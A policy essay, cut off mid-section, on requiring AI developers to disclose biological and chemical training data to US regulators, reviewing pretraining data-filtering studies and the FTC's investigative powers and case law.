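# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Training Data to US Federal Regulators, and the FTC's Demands on AI Developers

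## What training data disclosure is and why biological risk brought it up

Training data disclosure is the practice of an AI developer telling someone outside the company what its model learned from. Training data includes any material used to train the model, such as text, computer code, biological sequences such as DNA, ratings from human reviewers, examples that other models wrote, and practice tasks. Disclosures vary widely in detail. A developer might name broad types of source in a sentence, list every dataset, or count how many times the model practised a given kind of problem.

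Some researchers and legislators in the United States want the law to require AI companies to disclose their training data to the federal government in enough detail to show which biological and chemical tasks a model was trained on. They worry that a model capable enough in those fields could help someone build a weapon, and that the companies know far more about their models than officials do.

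### What goes into a model, and who knows it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to shape, describes the making of a general-purpose model as a series of stages. In the first, staff collect raw material, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and convert the rest into a form the model can use. They may also remove chosen material so that the model does not learn it, which is called data filtering.

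Next, in pre-training, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever those predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A general language model learns biology at this stage along with many other subjects, from textbook chapters, journal articles or forum threads about why a cell culture died. A biological AI model, by contrast, learns mainly from data such as DNA or protein sequences.

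Post-training then adapts the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a dataset from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer rewards or penalises the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The score can be based on people's preferences or, for tasks such as arithmetic and coding, on a program that checks the answer.

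Reinforcement learning does not fit the ordinary meaning of "data" well, because a practice task is a problem plus a way of scoring attempts at it. A harmless example could be built from a test that Anthropic (2026) describes in its Transparency Hub, a public set of summaries of its Claude models. The test uses real protein engineering projects. The model receives some candidate proteins with their laboratory results, learns what the researchers were trying to improve, and must rank new candidates whose results it has not seen. Anthropic uses this to evaluate models, but it would become a practice task if a developer ran it during training and used every score to update the model's weights. A list of datasets might show the task as one line or omit it, even if the model had repeated it many thousands of times.

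Leaving post-training out of a disclosure would matter more now than it once did. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from larger models and more training data.

Nobody has read a pre-training dataset from end to end, but a developer's staff know where the material came from, which filters they ran over it and which practice tasks they built or bought. This knowledge can be spread across several companies, because different developers sometimes carry out different stages of training and because one model may learn from the outputs of another, which researchers call distillation. Even within one company, a model's training data can include the data behind an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a life-sciences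 model that the company made by training its general model, GPT-5.5, a little further, so a full account of what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 learned from would have to include everything that went into GPT-5.5.

### How little developers say

Bengio and colleagues observe that companies usually limit what they share about their training data, partly for good reasons. Secrecy protects intellectual property, keeps a competitive lead and can make a model more secure. It can also hide bad practice, such as using copyrighted work without a licence. Whatever the reason, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the data affect a model's safety.

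The public statements contain little detail. Anthropic's hub describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September 2026, in two sentences. The first lists publicly available information from online sources, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data from other models. The second mentions cleaning and filtering. Anthropic uses the same two sentences, apart from the model's name, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so a reader cannot learn from them how the three models' data differ, or whether any of the three was trained on biology tasks.

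GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a starker case because OpenAI built it for biology and offers it only to organisations it has vetted. Its system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards) describes six biological and chemical risk tests and gives the number of questions in some of them. But it describes the training data added beyond GPT-5.5 only as related to "beneficial life sciences capability". An official could read the card and learn almost nothing about that data, despite learning a fair amount about how OpenAI tested the model.

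In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat this as part of a wider information gap between industry and government. As evidence that the gap does harm, they point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the large general models on which developers build most current systems. They contrast AI with aviation, where regulators have the authority to make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. The comparison is fair on access, but aviation inspectors also have settled standards to inspect against. Bengio and colleagues are clear that AI has no equivalent, since computer scientists cannot yet give quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

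### Three possible recipients

"Disclosure" can mean telling the public, telling a regulator in confidence, or opening the records to an outside auditor. People who favour one may well oppose another.

Publication lets anyone check a company's claims, including independent scientists. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company prepared for the European market, is a current example of publication. But rivals can also read public documents, and so might someone looking for instructions for a biological weapon. A precise public list of the biological datasets that most improved a model could be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread.

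A confidential report to a regulator can be more detailed than a public disclosure. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose sending descriptions of data collection, curation, filtering and human feedback only to government, because this material is commercially sensitive. Findings about risk would also go to independent experts and to other developers who contribute reports of their own. They admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a technique for making a model behave well can be both a safety measure and a commercial asset. They also say the government body receiving the reports should be able to keep them secret, understand them and act on them impartially.

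An outside auditor inspects the records or the data and reports a conclusion without passing on the contents. The regulator might then learn that a developer's list is complete without holding the list itself. Developers already let outsiders test finished models. For example, METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examined Claude Opus 5.5 for its ability to do AI research. Auditing a model's training data is a different task and requires a different kind of access.

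The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is an odd candidate to receive training data disclosures, because it does not license AI models and has no biosecurity mandate. It acts against unfair and deceptive business practices and, together with the Justice Department, enforces competition law. But it can compel companies to answer questions, and in 2023 it ordered OpenAI to describe its training data in a consumer-protection investigation. Kolt and colleagues list the FTC as a possible US recipient, along with the National Security Council, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and what was then the US AI Safety Institute. They add that different bodies may suit different information, and that biosecurity agencies might be better placed to assess biosecurity reports. By their criteria, the FTC appears to have strong legal authority but limited expertise in biology.

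### Why biology, and why now

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns weapons that do not yet exist. In an outside review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

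Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it has not reached CB-2. The company has not shown that the model can help a novice make a working weapon, but it found Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models that it had placed in the CB-1 category as a precaution. In discussing Mythos 5.1, it says that nobody can be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. For its CB-2 judgment, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who tested Opus 5.5 by hand. They found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it leaned on abstracts, and made errors that a user without the right training would miss.

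The margin on CB-2 may not be wide. In June 2026 Anthropic called the same judgment "much less clear" for Claude Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-1 no longer applies only to the largest models. Anthropic now applies it to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October 2026 for work like summarising documents. OpenAI uses a different scale but reaches a similar judgment. It treats both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical.

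Experts disagree about how much danger these labels indicate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also report that other experts think a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, tasks a chatbot does not do for them. Earlier controlled studies found that AI gave people little or no help, though the groups of participants were small and possibly unrepresentative. A more recent study found that it helped substantially.

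Better studies would settle some of this, but they are hard to run. A researcher who directly tested whether a model helps people make a weapon could break national security law or an international treaty. So evaluators use harmless stand-ins, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing a low-risk bacterium, and infer from the results how much the model would help with a weapon. Stronger tests also need people who are hard to find. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 and skipped the exercises with human experts and participants because the model was not at the frontier. That is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it means that, at present, the company selling the models decides which ones deserve closer testing.

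### The proposal in its simplest form

A regulator that knows which biochemical tasks a model was trained on can decide for itself which models to examine. A biochemical task here is any defined piece of biological or chemical work, and most are benign. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on tasks such as predicting how potent or toxic a candidate drug will be, analysing genomic data, and finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure.

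Suppose two developers each file a report on how they trained a model. The first model was trained to summarise clinical trials. The second was trained for many thousands of rounds to diagnose failed experiments and predict which proteins would bind to each other. A regulator with enough specialists to examine one model would start with the second. The reports would help a small staff decide what to test, but they would not show that the second model is dangerous, and very likely it is not. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five tiers by risk and places the vast majority in the bottom tier, which has no restrictions.

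The scheme assumes that the type of data a model learns from affects what it can do. Bloomfield and colleagues put this strongly, calling the two "intimately tied." Experiments in which developers filtered viral data out of biological models lend this some support. A report could record what is loosely called exposure, the amount and kind of training material that bears on a task. Exposure does not guarantee ability, and the developers' own documents contain hints both that it predicts ability and that it does not.

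GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a hint that a model's capabilities depend on what it was trained on. After extra training in the life sciences, it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical risk test except virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI says it had no specific training in virology. A regulator who had read a list of its training tasks would have guessed this pattern. But this is only one test. OpenAI also discusses a larger shortfall against GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a second explanation because Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer.

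Evidence from cybersecurity hints at the opposite. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and that any skill the model has there probably reflects its general improvement. If biology works the same way, a model could become more dangerous even if its list of practised biochemical tasks stayed empty, and the regulator in the example above would have examined the wrong list.

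## Deciding whether to ask: what training data shows about a model's biochemical abilities

The argument for compulsory disclosure has three premises: the data a model learns from shapes what it can do, developers know what that data is, and tests of finished models miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. If all three hold, a regulator who reads a developer's training record will have a better idea of which models to examine and what to look for.

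The argument for asking about training data depends on whether abilities follow particular kinds of data closely enough that a regulator could compare two reports and say which model is more likely to be good at, for example, predicting how a mutation affects a protein. Several research groups have looked for such a link by removing data and measuring what abilities the model lost.

### Language models trained without the dangerous parts

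The cleanest experiment is to train two models the same way, but leave a chosen kind of data out of one training set. If only the model trained on that data has a given ability afterwards, the data caused the difference. Researchers mostly do this with small models, because each comparison requires another complete training run.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They filtered the training data for some of these models so that they would learn as little as possible about biological threats. They first used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of two filters then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pre-training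 and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Under the gentler filter, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those that looked harmless.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology related to threats but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model got about half of the questions right. On a harder version, in which a model rates each answer without comparing it with the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

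This is good evidence that the removed text had supplied the knowledge. It is less informative for a regulator comparing two developers, because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on a subject at once. The two developers would probably both have trained on some biology, but would differ in how much and what kind.

A team at Anthropic (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a small language model to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the documents above a threshold, and trained pairs of models from scratch with the same number of examples in each. Accuracy on a set of questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the team fairly describes the change as a 33% reduction in the margin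 above guessing. But that margin was under nine percentage points to begin with, so the experiment shows how filtering affects a model that was barely competent at the subject.

None of these experiments isolates chemistry. Chen and colleagues included chemical weapons in their filter but give only one combined score, which doesn't show how much of the change came from chemistry questions. They found that when they set the filter too strictly, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, so harmful and harmless chemistry are evidently hard to separate in the training data. For example, a drug company trains a model on toxicity records to discard harmful compounds early, but the same model can also be used to pick out the most harmful ones. A report that listed "toxicity data" would therefore describe many legitimate drug-discovery models.

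Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous skills because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have such skills at a level worth measuring. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the individual medical tokens. Removing tokens worked far better. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

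The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened as the models grew, which lends some support to the case for disclosure over the range measured so far. Data may matter even more in the largest commercial models, but the three studies don't show that. Among the models in them whose developers give a size, the largest has 6.9 billion parameters, and none of the studies reproduced the long reinforcement learning that developers now apply after pre-training.

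### Models trained on biology alone

Biological AI models offer a better test because their training data is narrower and researchers can sort it by organism. Developers deliberately left gaps in the training data of two well-known models.

Researchers at the Arc Institute and elsewhere trained the model Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi). Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model predicts these genomes poorly. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the output was effectively random. But on human and bacterial proteins, it was competitive with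 the best models of a similar design.

However, there is no otherwise identical Evo 2 trained with the excluded viruses, so the size of the exclusion's effect is unknown. Viral proteins might have been difficult for the model even with that data.

Tests of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, suggest that a model's biochemical abilities depend on its training data. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus-related data from the open version, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also trained an unfiltered version for comparison and measured how well each ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with laboratory results and 0 is no relation. On viral proteins, the unfiltered model scored 0.28 and the filtered one 0.17. On all other proteins,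 the scores were 0.46 and 0.45. Filtering therefore removed a good part of the model's ability with viral proteins, but that ability was modest even with the data included. Filtering had less effect on predicting the structures of viral proteins, where the accuracy score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56.

The most thorough experiment appeared in October 2026, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared unfiltered models with versions trained on progressively less viral data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms.

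Filtering made every model worse at filling in hidden parts of viral protein sequences, but barely changed performance on other proteins. The loss in predicting the effects of mutations was statistically clear only in the two largest models. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory results by 0.124 on viral proteins. Increasing model size did not make up for the missing data. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071, roughly 36% as much, for a model trained with no viral proteins. The two improved equally on non-viral proteins.

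The most useful results for designing a report show which data mattered. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the training entries and the widest removed 4.8%, yet the narrowest alone produced almost two thirds of the damage to sequence prediction. A report that gave only the volume of viral data would not have shown this. The damage also varied by type of virus. One family accounted for most of it, while mutation predictions for two others hardly changed. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the model generally performed about as well as before on the families that remained.

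Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ViroBench*, tested 66 existing models of DNA and RNA on viral genomes. They found that variety in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters, which is compatible with the conclusion above. To check this, they trained a small model on more diverse data, and it beat its much larger original version by 67.5%. They also found that a sequence a model rates as highly probable may fail to encode a working protein. Several of the filtering results above are based on how well a model predicts sequences, so they may reveal less about practical ability than they appear to.

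Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could account for some of the differences. They also measured skill with viral proteins and did not try to measure danger. Nobody has a test that uses this skill to estimate danger for models of this kind.

### What developers know about their own data

The experiments leave little doubt that some training data gives certain abilities to some models. Disclosure helps only if the developer can also say which data its model learned from.

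Companies certainly hold some of the information a regulator would want. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had publicly announced that they filter harmful material out of pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they judged the result. A company that runs a filter has its own settings and can count the deleted documents, so it could report both without any new science. *The time window before biological AI spreads* raises the same concern about biological models whose data is proprietary or under state control.

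It is easier to know where training data came from than what it contains. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they asked a language model to write some and tried six ways of detecting them. The best detector scored 0.96 on a measure that counts both missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect this happened because real documents differ from the invented ones. If a frontier developer's own researchers could not predict which labels would be useful, a regulator should be wary of a report stating that, say, 0.2% of the training text was hazardous.

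A model can also learn about a subject from material that no one would label as covering it. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained short French phrases, and the model learned basic French from them. A list of datasets would have described the material as English text. Similarly, a model could learn some virology from a general news archive, and a developer could omit this from a report in good faith.

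The French was in the data all along, so a case like this is consistent with the claim that data shapes ability, but it weakens the claim that a summary of the data will reveal the ability.

### What tests miss

Tests of a finished model are incomplete because the people who design them choose tasks based on the risks they worry about. A regulator can use the training record to find what the tests missed. If the record shows that a developer trained its model heavily to diagnose failed experiments, but its published safety tests cover only textbook facts, the regulator can ask for a test of that skill.

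Existing tests can also mislead about the abilities they do cover. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer in WMDP-Bio would score 46%, close to their unfiltered model's score, so they wrote stricter versions of the test. A regulator who saw only the headline score might have mistaken a test-taking shortcut for knowledge of biology.

A training record also helps here, because interpreting a test score requires knowing what data the model was trained on. *ViroGym* (2026), a set of tests for models of viral proteins, includes a task about predicting how a pandemic virus evolves. The test is fair only if the model's training data ended before the events it has to predict. *ViroGym* therefore includes a table of each model's training data and cut-off date, and it leaves ESM3 out of the main ranking because that model's data includes later sequences. The table also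 lists ESM3 as having kept viral sequences in training. EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related data from the open version, so the entry may refer to a different version or be a mistake. A training record is of little use unless it identifies the exact model.

Opponents of disclosure can reasonably reply that a training record adds something only when it prompts a test the regulator would not otherwise have run, and that none of the filtering studies looked for such a case. The researchers knew what they had removed and chose tests to match. A regulator would instead have to start with a long list of mostly harmless data and identify an ability that nobody had named yet. This approach might work well, but these experiments do not show that it does. A fair trial would give experts the training records of several models and ask them to predict each model's strengths and weaknesses. It would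 then compare their predictions with those of experts who had only the models' general test scores.

### Abilities that a training record would not show

A model can become good at a task without any record of practice at it, and this happens in several ways.

A model may generalise from other proteins to viral ones. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral proteins still improved at viral tasks as they grew, though more slowly. At the largest size, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered precision by only 2.8 percentage points in predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other. Filtering also did less harm to predictions of whether a mutation makes a viral protein less stable than to predictions of whether the protein still functions well. This would make sense if stability follows much the same rules in all proteins. A regulator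 who assumed that these models had no ability with viruses because they had no viral training data would have been wrong about all of them.

Bloomfield and colleagues, who support controls on sensitive pathogen data, acknowledge the problem. Their scheme assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, as well as genetic sequences, before it acquires the most worrying abilities. But they note that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and spread. If large models can generalise well enough from such data, they write, the scheme would need revision. They call for systematic experiments on what happens when developers include or leave out particular datasets. The study by Maiwald and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Bloomfield paper, is this sort of work, though it covers only sequences.

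A language model can also use information that someone gives it during use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave their models the relevant abstract with each question. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Many commercial models can now search the web or consult a company's files, so what a model learned in training is only part of what it can draw on. This matters somewhat less, O'Brien and colleagues note, if the information is easy to find with a search tool, because a person could have found it without the model and the model's help may be worth little. It matters more when the difficult part is understanding or combining the documents.

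Later training can restore abilities that filtering removed, so a report on pre-training may become inaccurate as soon as someone adapts the model.

Data written by other models poses a different problem. Rathi and Radford describe an experiment in which researchers suppressed certain knowledge in one model, then trained a new model on its outputs. The new model performed about as well as one trained only on harmless data, so the suppression seems to have carried over. Presumably knowledge can carry over the same way. If so, a report that a model was trained on ten million model-written lessons would mean little without a description of the model that wrote them. Developers of biological models use such data too. EvolutionaryScale trained the open ESM3 on 2.78 billion natural proteins plus synthetic sequences, for a total of 3.15 billion sequences.

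O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents about biological threats so that the facts were wrong. They then trained their filtered models on the results, hoping to make the models' lack of knowledge about these threats more durable. Instead, the models' scores on the threat questions often rose. The researchers doubt that the models learned correct facts from the false documents, and suspect that the biological vocabulary helped them exploit shortcuts in the test. The result is weak evidence that knowledge is passed on through model-written data, but it shows how hard it can be to predict the effect of training on a given batch of such data.

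### How much a regulator could infer

A made-up example helps show how much these gaps matter. Suppose 10 of 100 models have an ability that a regulator would want to know about. From the training reports, the regulator picks out 8 of those 10, along with 27 of the other 90 whose developers used similar data for harmless purposes. It tests all 35 and finds the ability in 23% of them, compared with the 10% it would expect if it chose models at random. Only 2 models with the ability remain among the 65 untested.

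Now suppose that generalisation, run-time documents and model-written data hide more of the connection, so that the regulator picks out only 4 of the 10 models with the ability. If it still picks out 27 others by mistake, 13% of its tests find the ability, which is hardly better than chance, and six models with the ability go untested. A regulator that treated the untested models as safe would be worse off than one that had never asked for the training data, because it would be confident without good reason.

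Biological AI models are probably closer to the first case. They learn from narrower data, most of them do not read documents when used, and in the best experiment available, their abilities depended on which groups of organisms were in the training data. Some protein models do look up related sequences while they work, and Maiwald and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective for those. General language models look more like the second case. Their training data is too large and mixed for anyone to describe fully, they can reason from supplied text, and developers improve them in ways that carry over from one subject to another. For example, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 probably gained its cyber skills from general improvement.

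The inference from training data to a model's abilities is strongest where much of the data is already public. The developers of Evo 2 released their entire training dataset, and ESM-2 learned from a public protein database, so a federal reporting duty would add little to what is known about either model. It would add more for closed biological models. Brixi and colleagues list two protein models as closed, xTrimo and the largest version of ESM3.

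GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is between the two types because it is a general model with extra life-sciences training. A description of all the training data for its parent model, GPT-5.5, would be enormous and hard to interpret. A description of the added material would be short, and a regulator could compare it with the differences between the two models' test results. Asking about added biological and chemical training is therefore more promising than asking about all of pre-training. A developer's report of such training gives the regulator grounds to test the model, but the regulator still has to test a capable general model if its developer reports none.

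## Choosing the legal power: what the FTC can compel and on what grounds

The FTC has two legal powers it might use to make a developer disclose a model's added biological or chemical training. Companies have to answer demands made under either one. The FTC uses a civil investigative demand (CID), which is similar to a subpoena, to investigate a possible violation of the law. It uses a Section 6(b) order to make companies file reports for a study, and it can do so without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

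### Investigating a suspected violation

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1* sets out the procedure for civil investigative demands (CIDs). The FTC may send one to anyone it has reason to believe holds information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation. The recipient need not be the suspect, so in an inquiry into an AI developer, the FTC could also send a CID to a company that had sold the developer practice tasks.

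The FTC can demand documents, physical objects, written reports, answers to questions, sworn testimony, or any combination of these. If a developer has no document listing its biochemical tasks, the FTC could demand a written report that lists them. The agency's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), also allow it to demand electronic media for testing or sampling, so in principle it could ask for part of a dataset as well as a description.

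In exchange, each CID must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken, describe the material clearly enough for the recipient to identify it, and allow a reasonable time to respond. In an inquiry into biochemical training, stating the conduct would be the hardest requirement to meet. Teaching a model to predict toxicity is an ordinary part of drug discovery, so the FTC would have to explain what was wrong with it.

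Once the Commission has passed a resolution authorising compulsory demands, a single commissioner can issue a CID. An FTC investigator can serve it by hand or by registered mail, and can serve companies abroad. The recipient must normally meet FTC staff within 14 days and bring people who understand its records. For an AI developer, that would probably mean engineers who know how the company logs its training runs. Senior FTC staff can narrow the questions or extend the deadline, so this meeting is the company's best chance to make the request manageable. The Commission will not usually consider an objection later if the company did not raise it in these discussions.

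A company that still objects can petition the Commission, the same agency that sent the demand, to limit or quash (cancel) it. The company must file within 20 days of service, or by the deadline for answering if that is sooner, unless an investigator grants more time. The deadline for the disputed parts pauses while the Commission decides, but the company must answer the rest.

The FTC cannot itself punish a company for refusing to answer a CID. It has to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and a company that disobeys the order is in contempt. According to FTC guidance to recipients, if a company loses its petition and still does not comply, the agency's lawyers will start court proceedings within 30 days of the deadline. A company that answers must do so under oath, and a responsible person must certify that it has supplied everything the FTC asked for.

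### Studying a whole industry

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require "annual or special" reports about a company's business, conduct and practices. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders for an Up-Close and Personal* (2026) explains that the FTC can use this power for broad studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose. The agency could therefore ask every leading developer the same questions about biochemical training without accusing any of them.

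The FTC may not use Section 6(b) orders to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, because Congress requires it to use civil investigative demands for that. But it can study a practice that it already thinks is probably illegal, so a company that receives an order would be unwise to assume that the study carries no enforcement risk. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that undisclosed personalised pricing, in which a company uses someone's personal data to decide what to charge them, would probably break the law. Two months later it opened a Section 6(b) study of the same practice.

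The pricing orders show how quickly the process can move. On 28 October 2026, both sitting commissioners voted to send them to nine companies, according to National Law Review (2026). Each company must meet FTC staff within 14 days of receiving its order and file a report, sworn to by a company official, within 45 days. If a company fails to file, the FTC can sue, and daily penalties can start after a 30-day grace period, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026).

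The FTC's questions about pricing would adapt well to AI training. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes how companies use personal data to set prices* reports that the FTC wants Delta, Uber, Walmart and the others to explain the formulas, software and data behind their prices, identify outside suppliers, and say when employees override the results. A similar order to AI developers might ask which biological datasets and practice tasks they used in training, who built them, and how heavily they used each one.

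The FTC may get answers in 45 days but take much longer to finish a study. It sent pricing orders to eight intermediary firms in July 2024, and its staff published summaries in January 2025, but National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing* (2026) notes that these came from an unfinished inquiry. The agency's current leaders complain that the study covered consultancies instead of the businesses that set prices, and so "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions." A study of AI training could have the same problem if the FTC questioned only the firms that sell datasets, which may not know how developers used them. It could also be out of date by publication because developers often release new models.

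The choice of nine companies probably reflects the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more recipients. Nine orders would cover the leading American developers of general models but could miss much of the field of biological AI. The FTC Act mostly covers organisations that operate for their own profit or their members'. The Arc Institute, which helped to train the DNA model Evo 2, is a nonprofit, so the FTC would have trouble ordering it to report.

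Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to file "annual" reports, so it can use the power to collect the same information every year. It has done this for decades with sales and advertising figures from the largest cigarette companies. It could try something similar with AI developers, though a future Commission could drop the programme just as easily as it was started.

### When a court will enforce a demand

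The courts' basic test for an agency's demand for information comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to file special reports showing whether they were obeying an earlier order about how they priced and sold salt. The producers refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the FTC. It held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court added that a demand can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the matter under inquiry, that it exceeds the agency's power to investigate.

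Later decisions mostly favour the FTC. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a company objecting to the burden of a demand must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business. In *FTC v. Ken Roberts* (2001), the same court said it would refuse enforcement for lack of jurisdiction only when the agency plainly had none. A large AI developer would struggle to meet the *Texaco* standard if it objected to listing its biochemical tasks. It would have a better case against a demand to classify every document it had used in pre-training. The FTC could also have trouble showing relevance, because courts judge it against the agency's stated purpose. For example, an investigation into privacy would not obviously justify questions about protein design.

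A recipient normally cannot challenge an FTC demand in court until the FTC goes to court to enforce it. The main recent exception involves Media Matters, a nonprofit media watchdog that reported in 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a CID covering 20 categories of information, including its finances and how it evaluates news sources, without stating the suspected violation or the relevant law. A district judge blocked the demand that August as probable retaliation for the group's journalism.

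In the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of three judges refused to lift the block on the FTC's demand while the agency appealed. They accepted evidence that the demand had already harmed Media Matters, which had held back some reporting and which other groups had stopped working with. Waiting for an enforcement suit that might never come could leave Media Matters with no remedy. But the judges called the facts "unique" and warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles."

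The appeal ended without a ruling on the merits. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, and Media Matters dropped its case on 4 May after the agency agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" one (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair*, 2025, still being updated). Media Matters also argued that a new Supreme Court decision in favour of an anti-abortion pregnancy centre confirmed a court's power to block an FTC demand before enforcement (Dreid, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*, 2026).

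Other groups have since won similar protection. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026) reports that a judge that May blocked demands to two medical organisations that support gender-affirming care, the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH). Such protection can be narrow. The FTC withdrew its demand to WPATH but pursued an enforcement action in Texas. Its lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that the injunction had covered only "one specific" CID.

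If answering a demand would be expensive or reveal trade secrets, an AI developer could negotiate with the FTC or petition it, but could not expect the same early relief from a court on those grounds alone. A developer that had publicly criticised the administration would have a stronger argument for going straight to court, especially if officials had attacked it by name before the demand arrived. The FTC could reduce the risk of such a challenge by explaining its suspicion and sending the same questions to comparable companies.

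### Whether Section 5 reaches biological misuse

A consumer-protection CID must concern a suspected violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 5 is an awkward fit for biological weapons because most of the people they would harm would never have used the model that helped make them.

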